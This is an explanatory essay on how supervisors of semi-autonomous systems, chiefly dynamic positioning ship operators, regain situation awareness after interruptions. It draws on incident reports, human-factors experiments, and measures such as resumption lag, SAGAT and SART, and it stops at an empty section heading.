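# Regaining situation awareness after interruptions when supervising semi-autonomous systems

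## The supervisor of a semi-autonomous system, and the argument for recovery tools

A person who supervises a largely automated system usually has other work as well. The system keeps running while they do that work, so when they return they have to find out what has changed before they can safely act. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this situation awareness recovery. Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, argued that such systems were spreading, that little research had gone into tools that speed recovery, and that incidents could be very costly. They studied the dynamic positioning operator, who works at sea and spends long stretches monitoring an automated system that is working well.

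### Holding a ship in place

A dynamic positioning (DP) system keeps a vessel on one spot, or on a set path, without anchors or mooring lines. Drilling rigs, cable layers, dive support ships and the tankers that load crude oil from floating production vessels all use DP. The computer controls three of a ship's six motions: surge (forward and back), sway (side to side) and yaw (the heading). According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Introduction to Dynamic Positioning (DP) Systems* (2019), the computer takes the vessel's position from satellite, acoustic, laser, microwave or taut-wire references, its heading from gyrocompasses and the wind from wind sensors. It uses these to calculate the forces on the hull, then commands the thrusters to counter them.

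The equipment is very reliable, partly because the more demanding vessels carry spares for nearly everything. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sorts DP vessels into three classes in its *Guidelines for vessels and units with dynamic positioning (DP) systems* (2017), based on how a single fault can affect them. A class 1 vessel may lose position after one fault. A class 2 vessel should hold position if any one active component fails, such as a generator or a thruster, and a class 3 vessel should also do so after losing a whole compartment to fire or flooding. "Losing position" means leaving the limits set for the job in progress, which may be no wider than the reach of a hose or a gangway.

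The operator enters the desired position and heading and then monitors the weather, the power supply, the thrusters, the control system and the vessel's remaining capacity to hold its position. Two experienced operators told van der Kleij and colleagues that one of their main strategies was to look for changes. A change in thruster power, for example, can indicate that a thruster is not working properly. Bainbridge (1983) had already given a general reason to look for changes in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control. She argued that an automatic controller counteracts a disturbance and so hides it until the trend is beyond control. A ship's position on the display can therefore stay steady while its thrusters work harder and harder to maintain it.

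Fiander (2024), in *Are DPOs overconfident in the technology?*, considers a shuttle tanker whose main propeller fails and drives at full ahead while the tanker is about 70 metres behind a production vessel, loading oil for some 20 hours. The operator must first decide whether anything has failed, since a vessel on DP always moves a little. The thruster display on the DP console is most likely to give the first clue, but its reading may come from a faulty signal, so the operator checks it against the separate thruster panel. The operator also has to look up speed, direction and distance, and interpret the alarms. In simulations the first alarms sounded 9 to 12 seconds after the failure, and one run produced twelve alarms in under three minutes. Once the operator knows what is wrong, the options are to try to stop the tanker in the remaining gap, to turn the bow away while stopping, or to leave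 the failed propeller running and steer past. The right choice depends on how heavily laden the tanker is, what other propellers it has and how much room is left. Supply vessels tend to have less room. In *Monitoring and Identification of DP Operators Behavioural Traits and Common Errors*, Bogachenko and Pipchenko say these vessels work at roughly a hull's width from an installation.

A position sensor can fail with less warning. The International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA) collects incident reports from DP vessels and publishes them anonymously. Its *DP Event Bulletin 03-24* (2024) describes an incident in which the operator was at the console, waiting for the thrusters to bring the vessel back, while the vessel moved further off. The position references still appeared to be online. An alarm indicated that the system had accepted no references only when the operator switched surge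 and sway to the joystick. The operator then steered clear by hand.

IMCA's *Importance of familiarisation and paying attention* (2025) describes an operator who, unlike that one, was not watching. A class 3 vessel was drilling in good weather, and a senior operator, just back on board after a crew change, took his first watch at 09:00. While doing the hourly checks and reading himself in, he accidentally put the DP system on standby, which dropped all the position references. No alarm sounded. He then left the desk for an unrelated task, against the master's standing orders. At 09:42 the loss of references was noticed, and the operator regained automatic control by bringing a second console into use. The system had been inactive for 3 minutes and 52 seconds, and the vessel had moved 34 metres. Under IMO's guidelines, no single inadvertent act at the panel of a class 2 or 3 vessel should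 lead to a loss of position, but such accidents recur. Fiander describes another operator, evidently relaxed, whose foot touched the standby button twice within four seconds during offshore loading.

### Interrupted, and out of the loop

Engineers call this work supervisory control. A computer runs the control loop, and a supervisor, whatever their job title, gives it goals, receives its reports and intervenes when needed. Van der Kleij and colleagues prefer to call the machine "semi-autonomous" rather than "autonomous" because the person is an active part of the system. The machine copes with the situations its designers foresaw, but it needs a person who can improvise when a critical component fails or something unforeseen happens. The researchers also compare the DP operator to an "exception manager", a term they take from Dekker and Woods (1999) for someone who leaves the automation alone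 until it fails and then takes over its tasks.

To take over well, the supervisor needs situation awareness. Mica Endsley, who first formally defined the term in 1988, divides it into three levels. The first is perception, such as seeing that the distance from the set position is growing. The second is comprehension, such as understanding that the distance is growing because the system has no position references, and not because of a gust. The third is projection, such as working out how soon the vessel will reach the limit of its hose or drill pipe if nobody acts. Each level builds on the one before it, and in the standby incident the trouble began with perception. The operator did not take in the signs at the desk that the system was in standby, and IMCA traced his wrong assessment to a mismatch between his mental model and the actual state of the system.

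Interruptions are one of two things that commonly reduce this awareness. An interruption is a break in one task, caused by another, after which the person intends to return to the first. Supervising a ship is a dynamic task, meaning that the situation keeps changing while the DP operator is away, whereas someone who puts down a book to answer the telephone finds the page as they left it. The resumption lag, the time from the end of the interruption to the first action on the resumed task, therefore has to include both remembering what one was doing and finding out what has happened since.

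A supervisor can also lose track without leaving the chair. Someone who no longer follows what the automation is doing, and is therefore slow to take control, is "out of the loop". A long, uneventful watch is enough to cause this. Bainbridge, citing mid-twentieth-century vigilance experiments, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that automatic alarms must do the monitoring, and then asked who would notice when the alarms stopped working.

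Her paper is best known for its account of why supervisors find it so hard to intervene. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Manual skill deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when they have to take over, which happens when something is wrong and the task needs more skill than usual. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

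She also described something close to situation awareness before the term was in general use. She noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act quickly doesn't have this time and acts on minimum information.

Operators can be out of practice, know too little about the system, or lose track of the current situation. These are separate problems, though they can look alike from outside in an incident. IMCA's *Switching to manual mode caused loss of position* describes a supply vessel that suffered a thruster failure and continued to hold position, as designed. The operator switched out of automatic control to leave the area, and the vessel touched the platform. Nothing in IMCA's account suggests an interruption. IMCA blamed a lack of knowledge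 of how the system should perform, and found that the vessel could have left unharmed under automatic control. A display of recent changes would not obviously have helped someone who misjudged what the system could still do.

### The argument in five premises

Van der Kleij and colleagues argue for recovery tools over a few pages, without numbering their steps. The division into five premises below is a reconstruction, and other divisions are possible.

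1. Semi-autonomous systems are spreading, and they keep a person as backup.
2. That person has other work, so their awareness of the system lapses.
3. Without help, the person recovers awareness more slowly or less completely than emergencies allow.
4. Suitable displays can improve recovery.
5. Little research has gone into such displays.

The conclusion is that supervisors need better tools for recovering awareness.

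The first half of premise 1 is empirical, since DP vessels can be counted. Van der Kleij and colleagues say the number of these vessels rose over the preceding decade with offshore oil, gas and wind work. The second half, that the systems still need people, is closer to a definition, since a system that needed nobody would not be semi-autonomous. It also involves a forecast, because the argument would no longer matter if full autonomy were about to arrive. Van der Kleij and colleagues did not expect a fully autonomous DP system in the near future.

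The second premise combines a psychological claim with a claim about the supervisor's job. The psychological claim applies across domains. Attention is limited, and a person who shifts it to one task withdraws it from another. People often miss even large changes in a scene when they aren't paying enough attention or something masks the moment of change (change blindness), and they greatly overestimate how well they would notice such changes. Whether the supervisor has other work depends on the domain's staffing and rules, and on how closely people follow those rules. Van der Kleij and colleagues describe DP operators as frequently interrupted, sometimes for long periods. Fiander holds that an operator at the desk should do nothing else, not even answer the radio, but also lists radio calls, conversation and mobile phones among the things that bored operators turn to.

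The argument depends on the domain mainly through premise 3, which compares the time a person needs to recover with the time the emergency leaves them. Experiments can measure the first, but the second depends on the ship, car or chemical plant. Van der Kleij and colleagues give the example of a large oil platform that starts to drive towards another one, where the extra time for recovery "is often not available". Bainbridge had earlier sorted failures by speed. If the process can safely run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is enough. If it fails within a few seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response, and she thought that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For failures between these extremes, practised responses may give the operator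 some extra time. A recovery tool is most likely to help in that middle range, where a person can still make a difference but has to review the situation quickly.

Premise 4 is also empirical, but one has to establish it separately for each display. The reasoning is that part of recovery is finding out what changed during the absence, and a computer can track those changes continuously. DP systems already sound alarms when a value passes a limit. Van der Kleij and colleagues proposed a different aid, which detects significant changes in the readings and marks them on the screen, leaving the person to judge what they mean. They then tested it with students in a simulator.

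The fifth premise, unlike the others, concerns the research community rather than supervisors or machines. A literature search can test it, and it could have been true in 2018 but no longer be true. Van der Kleij and colleagues called the lack of research surprising given the possible consequences of incidents, especially at sea. They listed injuries and deaths, wrecked equipment, major pollution, and idle rigs, which lead to lost revenue and contractual problems.

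Those costs also explain why a few seconds of recovery time should matter, so they support the conclusion as well as the surprise. The conclusion does not strictly need premise 5. Supervisors could lack good tools despite extensive research if nobody installed what the researchers had designed, and they could have good tools even if little research had been published. The first four premises and the costs support the claim that supervisors need help, and adding the fifth makes it a case for more research.

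## What counts as recovering awareness, and how it is measured

The third premise requires a figure for how long a person takes to recover awareness of the system. To measure that time, a researcher has to decide when recovery starts, when it ends and what to record in between.

Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues (2014) named the process in *Situation Awareness Recovery*, which some authors cite as 2013 because it appeared online that year. They observed that situation awareness rises and falls during a task, and defined recovery as the process of regaining it after a drop, whatever the cause. The definition does not specify how much awareness must return before a person counts as recovered, so anyone who uses it has to choose a threshold.

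Gartenberg and colleagues ran two experiments that used interruptions to lower situation awareness. In the first, participants watched short videos of an operator doing a supervisory control task. Some were then interrupted and others were not, and the researchers tested their situation awareness with a questionnaire. In the second, participants guided vehicles to targets themselves, and the interruption was a visual search task in a different panel. The researchers identified four signs of recovery. People returning from an interruption had longer resumption lags, made shorter fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot), scanned more objects, and more often looked again at objects they had already seen. The researchers explained this pattern with memory for goals, a theory of how suspended intentions fade and how cues revive them.

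An earlier experiment from the same group compared eye movements with and without an interruption. Gartenberg, McCurry and Trafton (2011), in *Situation awareness reacquisition in a supervisory control task*, had participants steer several drones around hazards. In one condition, participants had to complete an extra payload task each time a drone reached its target, and in the other they continued without it. After the payload task, participants quickly scanned a varied group of objects they had looked at before. Those without the task looked slowly at a few objects that were new to them. The researchers concluded that people returning from an interruption are reinstating old goals and plans, while people who were not interrupted are looking out for new and changing events.

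All four signs describe how people behave after an interruption. That behaviour may not restore awareness, since someone can glance at twenty objects and take in very little. To show recovery, a researcher also needs to measure what the person knows at different moments after returning.

### Recovery and its neighbours

A person can fail to resume an interrupted task even if they missed no changes during the interruption. Sasangohar, Scott and Donmez (2013), in *Interruption Management and Recovery in Time-critical Supervisory-level Tasks*, describe an accident in which a call from air traffic control interrupted an airliner's crew during the preflight checklist. The crew never finished the list, so they didn't discover that the flaps were in the wrong position, and the aircraft crashed on take-off. The checklist had not changed during the call, and the crew only had to return to it.

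In a dynamic task, returning to the item one was working on before an interruption may be a mistake. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, point out that a returning controller should deal with the most urgent conflict between aircraft, which may not be the one they were working on. Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015), in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, doubt for a similar reason that memory alone can explain how people resume such work. They cite Salvucci's argument that the returning person has to reconstruct their picture of the problem. St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, likewise treat recovery in dynamic tasks as finding and absorbing the changes.

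Recovery also differs from building awareness for the first time. Bainbridge's process operators, who came in early before taking over, knew the plant well but had no picture of that day's running to restore. One of the four signs, looking again at objects already seen, can hardly apply to someone who has just walked in. Maintaining awareness is different too, because supervisors who have followed the system throughout make small updates and have no backlog of changes to find.

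Regaining control is also separate from recovering awareness. In the standby incident, the DP operator stopped the vessel moving off by restoring automatic control, which would have worked whether or not he understood why the position references had been lost. A supervisor can also work out exactly what is wrong but have no working thruster left to correct it.

### Five awkward cases

If nothing changed while the supervisor was away, their picture of the ship is still accurate, but they have no good reason to trust it until they have checked. It therefore seems reasonable to count the checking as recovery. A supervisor who checked nothing and assumed that everything was as before would also get every answer right on a questionnaire, so the evidence of recovery has to come from where the supervisor looked.

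A change that reverses itself is harder to classify. Suppose a thruster trips during a radio call and restarts, and every reading returns to its earlier value before the operator turns back to the console. The operator perceives the present state correctly but may still project wrongly, because a thruster that has tripped once may trip again. Endsley's third level, projection, can be used to decide whether recovery includes learning of the missed event. It does if the event changes what the operator should expect next, which a gust that has passed probably doesn't.

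Some interruptions provide information about the main task. Sasangohar and colleagues stress that in emergency response and military command, the person interrupting may have information the supervisor needs at once. On a ship, an engineer who comes to the bridge to report smoke in a thruster room distracts the operator from the console but also tells them something they urgently need to know. The operator's awareness of that problem improves while their awareness of everything else goes out of date, and a single score could hide both effects.

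An interruption therefore does not prove that awareness has dropped. *On the Nature of Interruptions in Complex Dynamic Tasks* reports related evidence from a simulated air traffic control experiment, although it tested memory for an intention rather than awareness of the whole scene. Participants had to remember to press an unusual key to hand over a flashing aircraft about a minute after an interruption. They got it wrong 31 per cent of the time on average, and the interruption did not change this rate.

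A supervisor can also lose awareness while still watching, like the DP operator who sat at the console while the vessel moved further off. Gartenberg and colleagues' definition covers this operator, who had lost awareness and could regain it. But the resumption lag can't be measured in this case, because it starts when an interruption ends and there was no interruption. A researcher would have to start timing from another point, perhaps the first alarm. Both of the Gartenberg studies used breaks of some kind, so the four signs may not hold for people who lose awareness without a break.

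In the last case, the system calls in a supervisor only when it needs help, and the supervisor has no earlier awareness of it. Strictly, this person is building awareness rather than recovering it. The distinction is less clear if they dealt with the same machine an hour ago and still remember some of the situation.

### Timing the return

Resumption lag is the easiest measure to take, since a computer can log it to a fraction of a second. It also varies with factors that ought to affect it. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) found that people took longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions. Other researchers call the same interval "reorientation time" or "interruption recovery time". The second name is misleading, as a hypothetical example shows.

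Two DP operators, Anna and Ben, are each about to turn the bow by five degrees when a radio call interrupts them. The call lasts a minute, and during it a thruster fails. Anna enters the new heading 2 seconds after putting down the handset, but notices the failed thruster only after 40 seconds, when the bow is slow to come round. Ben spends 9 seconds checking the thruster, power and wind displays, then rings the engine room about the failure. Measured by resumption lag, Anna recovered more than four times as fast. But if a researcher had stopped the simulation 10 seconds after the call and asked six questions about the ship, Anna might have answered two correctly and Ben five.

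Anna remembered what she had meant to do and did it, which is what a person resuming a static task should do. Someone who kept good track of the situation can also resume after a short lag, and someone who is thoroughly confused can take a long time, so we can't distinguish these people by lag alone.

Decision time is how long a person takes to reach a decision that depends on the situation. Measuring it would have revealed Anna's 40-second delay. Hodgetts and colleagues used both measures in a simulation in which participants defend a ship against aircraft. To judge an aircraft, a participant opens its details and counts how many of five attributes look threatening. The aircraft is non-hostile if none or one does, uncertain if two or three do, and hostile if four or five do. The researchers argue for studying more than the first few seconds after an interruption, and in their experiment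 decisions could remain slow for some time after participants had resumed the task.

Decision time is also an incomplete measure of awareness. A person may decide quickly by guessing, or may see the situation clearly but decide slowly because the choice is difficult. The measure covers only the decisions that people make. In the ship simulation, an aircraft that a participant has already judged can change and need judging again, and someone who judges new arrivals quickly may have missed the change. Hodgetts and colleagues therefore also scored how well participants defended the ship.

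### Asking the supervisor

Asking people what they know is the most direct way to measure their awareness. In the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed, the researcher freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks participants about the situation. The researcher can then check their answers against the simulator's data.

Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, used a yes-or-no version of this method (their Endsley is Tristan Endsley, not Mica). Participants ran a simplified aircraft cockpit, where their jobs included pumping fuel between tanks. A perception question might be whether a certain pump was on. A comprehension question might be whether the level in a tank was rising, which depends on all the pumps connected to it. A projection question might be whether the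 tank would pass its limit within 30 seconds. A few questions concerned the recent past, such as whether the aircraft had received any radio instructions in the last 30 seconds. A similar question could test whether an operator knows that the thruster tripped and restarted.

The main problem with using a freeze to study recovery is that it is another interruption. It stops the process the researcher wants to follow, so each freeze gives only one point on the recovery curve. Tracing the curve would mean freezing some runs after 5 seconds, others after 10 and others after 20, then combining results from many people. Blanking the screens also makes the questions a test of memory, so experts lose marks for readings they didn't memorise because they knew where to find them. Zhou and colleagues mention a related objection, that controllers understand traffic as a whole and separate questions about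 particular events may not capture this. The results also depend on which questions are asked, and Anna might look well informed if none of them were about the thrusters.

In the situation present assessment method (SPAM), the researcher asks questions without freezing the task or hiding the displays, and times the answers. A quick, correct answer suggests that the person knew the fact or knew where to look for it. A slow answer may only mean that they were busy, so researchers usually ask first whether the person is ready for a question and time that reply separately. During recovery, a question can also restore the awareness it is meant to measure. Asking Anna whether all her thrusters were running, for example, would send her straight to the thruster panel.

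### What a self-rating can support

Researchers can also ask people to rate their own awareness. Zhou and colleagues did this with the situation awareness rating technique (SART), partly because it does not disturb the task. Each person marks three 100-millimetre lines, for the demand on their attention (D), the attention they had to give (S, for supply) and their understanding of the situation (U). The score is

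$$SA = U - (D - S)$$

and can run from −100 to 200.

The participants in their first experiment were 44 new graduates in air traffic management, all men, with an average age of 23. They had trained on the same radar simulator. The researchers had calculated that they needed 52 participants, but eight withdrew before the start. Each participant guided five aircraft to a safe landing by adjusting heading, altitude and speed, while keeping the aircraft apart. In the interrupted group of 22, the telephone rang as the third aircraft entered the glide path. The caller asked the participant to tell the experimenter at once that next week's schedule had to change, which took about 15 seconds. The participant then returned to the radar task and filled in the SART form after the fifth aircraft landed.

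The interrupted group scored 73.18 on average and the uninterrupted group 86.36. The difference was statistically significant and, by the usual conventions, large (Cohen's d = −1.01), with the averages about one standard deviation apart. However, the standard deviations were very unequal, at 5.01 in the interrupted group and 17.74 in the uninterrupted group. The gap is about 0.74 of the uninterrupted group's standard deviation. It is also unclear how the two groups' experiences differed, because the "uninterrupted" participants also had to answer a telephone call and pass on a message. Zhou and colleagues write that the phone rang while these participants were completing the task, but also that they performed it continuously.

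The formula also allows the total score to fall when understanding has not changed. Suppose a participant rates understanding at 60, supply at 60 and demand at 40, for a score of 80. If a telephone call raises the demand rating to 53 and changes nothing else, the score drops to 67. That 13-point fall is about the size of the gap between the two groups. Zhou and colleagues compared total scores, so their comparison cannot distinguish a rise in demand from a real loss of understanding.

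The second experiment had 80 new participants, again male graduates, and varied whether the task and the interruption relied on sight or hearing. Half did the radar task, and half talked by radio with a pilot who had a problem. The interruption was either the telephone call or a picture puzzle, in which participants had 15 seconds to find at least nine heads hidden in a drawing of a tree. The average score was lowest, at 50.25, when the puzzle interrupted the radar task, and ranged from 66.5 to 74.5 in the other three combinations. Radar participants who took the telephone call averaged 72.25, close to the average for the interrupted group in the first experiment.

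This fits the theory that two tasks interfere with each other more when both use the eyes or both use the ears. All four groups were interrupted, so the experiment can rank the interruptions but can't show how much any of them reduced awareness. The puzzle and the telephone call also differ in more than which sense they use, and finding nine faces in 15 seconds may simply be harder than taking the call.

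The ratings support the modest claim that trainees felt less aware of what was happening in a simulated task when it had been interrupted. They cannot show how fast anyone recovered, because each person gave one set of ratings, after the task ended. People also cannot lower their ratings for changes they never noticed, so Anna might have rated her understanding highly if asked at the 10-second mark. In 2020 Mica Endsley published a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) on how objective and subjective awareness diverge. Zhou and colleagues call their results exploratory and recommend more objective measures, including eye movements.

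### Eyes, brain and heart

Eye tracking can follow a recovery moment by moment without asking the person anything. It is also the best evidence when nothing changed, because it shows whether the supervisor checked. But looks are hard to interpret. Hodgetts and colleagues associate short fixations with taking in information quickly, and long ones with heavy mental processing or trouble extracting the needed information. Ben and a confused novice might both look at many things. Looks back at earlier objects are also ambiguous when the objects move. An operator who looks back at the same place on a radar screen may find a different aircraft there, so it matters whether a study counts returns to a place or to an object.

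The signs of recovery also seem to depend on workload. *Eye Tracking to Evaluate the Effects of Interruptions and Workload* (2021) reports that people under high workload scanned more slowly and narrowly just after an interruption than just before it, with their gaze covering less distance per second and making shorter jumps. This did not happen under low workload. Gartenberg and colleagues had found quick scanning of many objects. The measures differ, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other, but a designer could not safely treat fast, wide scanning as the mark of a recovering supervisor, because one under high workload might scan slowly and narrowly while trying to recover.

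Smith and colleagues tried to predict awareness from a wider set of signals. They used six kinds of sensor to record 31 people's eye movements, electrical brain activity (EEG), blood oxygen in the front of the brain, heart activity, breathing and skin conductance. Each person ran the simulated cockpit for 24 minutes. The simulation froze every 1.5 to 2.5 minutes, and at each freeze the person answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness. The researchers adjusted the scores for the difficulty of the questions and averaged them over three successive freezes. They built statistical models on 80 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest.

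Q², the measure of prediction accuracy, is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average, and negative for less accurate ones.

| Model | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model using all six sensors | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Six single-sensor models, combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| EEG and eye-tracking models only, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

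The researchers tested whether the six-sensor models' results could be due to chance by shuffling the awareness scores 50 times and rebuilding the models each time. None of the shuffled versions did as well, so the signals do carry some information about awareness, most of which seems to come from the brain and the eyes. Smith and colleagues doubt that the predictions are accurate enough yet to act on in real time.

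The test was also easier than what a working system would face. Every participant contributed data for both building and testing each model, so it is unknown how well the models would work for new people. Each score averages three freezes, so neighbouring scores share some of the same answers, and a score held back for testing a model overlapped with scores used to build it.

The averaging is a separate problem for measuring recovery, because the freezes came about two minutes apart and each score combines moments spread over several minutes. Anna's 40 seconds of ignorance could fall entirely between two freezes.

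## Why recovery without help is slow and incomplete

St. John and Smallman's model divides recovery into four stages, each with its typical errors. The supervisor prepares before the interruption, reorients after it, detects what has changed, and finally assimilates the changes and chooses a response. Someone returning to a static task can skip the search for changes. This version of the model comes from the 2006 draft, and the published article, *Staying Up to Speed* (2008), may divide the stages differently.

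### Preparing for the interruption

Supervisors can prepare for an interruption only if they know it is coming. A ringing telephone gives them a few seconds to finish an entry, jot down where they were or ask a colleague to watch the screen. The typical error at this stage is failing to prepare, which makes the later stages harder. St. John and Smallman also list two timing errors, which are being distracted by a trivial call at a busy moment and reacting too late to a critical one. Some researchers have tried to prevent these errors by holding messages back until a lull in the work, and others by signalling how urgent a message is. In anaesthesia, Watson and Sanderson turned the patient's readings into a continuous background sound so that someone busy with another task could hear any significant change.

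A few seconds' warning seems to help less than one might expect. In *Task Interruption*, Altmann and Trafton (2004) ran four experiments with 96 students, who planned attacks in a computer game with simulated tanks. At intervals the students had to stop for 30 to 45 seconds to classify objects on a radar screen. An alert appeared 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds beforehand, depending on the experiment. During the warning, some students could still see the game and others saw a blank screen.

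Students took 3.8 seconds on average to make their first move after an interruption, twice the usual interval between moves. Those who saw the game during the warning were reliably faster than those who saw a blank screen only when the warning lasted 8 seconds. One explanation is that people need 6 to 8 seconds to find and memorize something on the screen that can serve as a reminder. That explanation is shaky because the gap seems to have opened when the blank-screen group became slower rather than when the other group became faster.

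The same researchers, Altmann and Trafton, later used shorter warnings with 375 students (*Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, 2007). Extending the warning from 0.3 to 4.3 seconds shortened the delay by only about a second. Whether the students could see the game during the warning made no reliable difference.

### "What was I doing?"

The typical errors in reorienting are losing one's place in the task or finding it again late. St. John and Smallman call the first a "lost goal stack", after an older idea in psychology that the mind stores goals like a pile of plates. On that view, a new goal goes on top, and when the person has finished with it, the previous one is underneath, intact and in the right order.

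Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, rejected the pile of plates. They argued that a goal is an ordinary memory, which fades and competes with other memories, and that the most active goal at any moment directs what the person does. They calculate a goal's activation, *m*, with a formula adapted from ACT-R, a general theory of thinking that researchers can run as a computer program:

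$$m = \ln\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, and *T* is the time in seconds since they formed it.

Anna, the hypothetical DP operator, was about to turn the bow by five degrees when the radio interrupted her. If she had called this goal to mind 20 times in the 10 seconds since forming it, its activation was ln(20/√10), or 1.84. The radio call then takes all her attention for 120 seconds. *n* is still 20, but *T* is now 130, because it is measured from when she formed the goal, not from when she last thought of it. The activation has fallen to ln(20/√130), or 0.56. Most of the loss comes early. The first ten seconds of the call reduce the activation by 0.35, and the last ten by only 0.04.

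Whether an activation of 0.56 is enough depends on Anna's other goals. Altmann and Trafton call the expected activation of the strongest competing goal the interference level. If Anna promised the caller to pass on a message, and thought about doing so ten times in the last five seconds of the call, that goal has an activation of ln(10/√5), or 1.50. When she puts down the handset, she will probably pass on the message instead of turning the bow. She might still turn the bow first, because activation fluctuates randomly and the weaker goal is sometimes more active for a moment. Rehearsing the turn more before the call would have made her more likely to remember it, but a heavily rehearsed goal stays active after the person has finished with it and then competes with newer ones.

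According to the theory, a suspended goal needs a cue to overcome this competition. The half-entered heading on the console could remind Anna of the turn and so raise that goal's activation. This works only if she had the heading and the goal in mind together before the call and sees the heading again afterwards. On a live display, an alarm page may have covered the heading by then, or someone else may have cleared the entry.

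Altmann and Trafton first tested the theory on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs and must repeatedly set one goal aside to achieve another. Monk and colleagues then tested the theory's predictions about interruptions by having students program a simulated video recorder and switching them to another task every few seconds. In the first experiment, the other task was to follow an erratically moving aircraft symbol with the mouse for 3, 8 or 13 seconds. The 12 students took an average of 1.55 seconds to make their next click on the recorder after an interruption, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks when they worked uninterrupted.

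The second experiment extended the interruptions to 58 seconds. If a goal loses most of its activation early, the resumption lag should rise steeply at first and then level off. The averages followed this pattern closely:

$$\text{lag in milliseconds} = 1032 + 189.4\,\ln(\text{length of interruption in seconds})$$

Lengthening an interruption from 3 to 13 seconds adds about 280 milliseconds on this curve, and lengthening it from 13 to 58 seconds adds about the same again. The curve fits six averages from 11 people, so it is weak evidence about any one person, but it helps explain why earlier experimenters missed the effect. Gillie and Broadbent (1989) used interruptions of 30 seconds and 2.75 minutes, a range in which the curve is nearly flat, and measured overall performance instead of the first moments after the return.

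The third experiment varied how much thought the interruption required. One group of 12 students looked at a blank screen, another followed the aircraft symbol, and a third listened to a series of letters and judged whether each came earlier or later in the alphabet than the one before. Their average lags were 1.32, 1.61 and 1.79 seconds, respectively. Longer interruptions increased the lag most in the letter group, where each extra second added about 39 milliseconds, compared with 11 in the blank-screen group.

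Monk and colleagues infer that the letters kept students from rehearsing their place in the task. Even the students with nothing to do took longer to resume after longer breaks, so the chance to rehearse did not fully preserve their memory of the goal. A buildup of competing goals over time might explain some of this pattern, and the researchers accept that interference contributes to forgetting. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) also found that people resumed a planning puzzle more slowly after longer and more complex interruptions.

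However, these delays are small, and an extra half-second before the next click would rarely matter on a ship. The students were resuming one simple action, such as pressing the button for the start time, and the lag includes only the time before that click.

The 375 students in the 2007 experiment had more to recall, such as which target they were attacking and how much fuel each tank needed. Altmann and Trafton timed the first ten responses after each of 13,377 interruptions. The responses became steadily faster for about 15 seconds, and the extra time over that period totaled 4 to 5 seconds.

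To explain the gradual speed-up, the researchers proposed that people recover their train of thought piece by piece, and that each piece helps to bring back the next. They assumed that each response requires one piece. The time for response number *p* is then

$$RT(p) = F e^{-A(p)}, \qquad A(p) = a + a^2 + \dots + a^{p-1}$$

*F* is the time for the first response, when nothing has yet come back to help, so *A*(1) = 0. The strength of the link between neighbouring pieces is *a*, between 0 and 1. With *F* = 4 seconds and *a* = 0.5, which are close to the values that fitted the students' data, the first four responses take 4.0, 2.4, 1.9 and 1.7 seconds, and later ones approach 1.5. The time above 1.5 seconds adds up to about 4.3 seconds across all responses, in line with the measured delay. The average link strength rose from 0.46 to 0.50 after the first 20 minutes of play, which the researchers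 attribute to students settling into regular procedures.

The game did not change during any interruption, so the students came back to exactly the position they had left. They needed the 4 to 5 seconds only to recover their own thoughts. A ship's supervisor also has to look for changes. Some of that looking may overlap with remembering, so one cannot simply add the two times.

### "What has changed?"

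When supervisors return from an interruption without help, the errors they typically make are missing a change or finding it late. A change that happens in view usually produces a flicker or movement that can draw the eye. If the supervisor is looking elsewhere when it happens, that signal is gone by the time they look back, and they can find the change only by comparing what they see with what they remember.

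People are bad at this comparison. In change blindness experiments, researchers alternate two pictures of a scene that differ in one prominent item, with a brief blank screen between them. Viewers need considerable time and effort to find the difference, even though they know there is one. A returning supervisor is worse off because they can't look at the earlier picture again and may not know that anything has changed.

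A person can also miss something in front of them when their attention is elsewhere. Simons and Chabris (1999) asked people to count the passes in a film of a basketball game, and many failed to notice a figure in a gorilla suit who walked into the picture, beat its chest and walked off. A DP operator intent on the heading could miss a change on the thruster display in the same way, even without a telephone call.

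St. John and Smallman break down the unaided search for changes into steps. The supervisor scans the display, matches the objects to those they remember, retrieves the earlier state of each, compares it with the present one and identifies the difference. Retrieval is a weak point because people mainly take in the details they need for their current task. Anna may never have stored the load on the stern thruster while she was planning her turn. If so, she has no earlier value to compare with the present one, and neither rehearsal during the call nor a reminder of her goal could have helped her.

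On a map, the supervisor must also match moving objects to the ones they remember. Suppose two aircraft with identical symbols are flying the same course at 900 kilometres an hour, one 15 kilometres behind the other. After a minute's interruption, the follower is exactly where the leader was. People often match objects over short gaps by how close they are to their old positions and how similar they look, and both clues would lead a controller to mistake the follower for the leader. If the follower has descended in the meantime, the controller will think the leader did. Labels on the symbols can prevent this mistake, but only if the controller read them before the interruption and remembers them. This is less of a problem on a DP console, where the reading for each thruster stays in its place and the operator needs to remember only its earlier value.

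St. John and Smallman report that people missed up to 48 per cent of significant changes when they monitored a simulated airspace without aids. Someone scanning for changes also doesn't know in advance which ones matter, and may spend the first seconds on a slight shift in the wind while a failed generator goes unnoticed.

### From the change to a response

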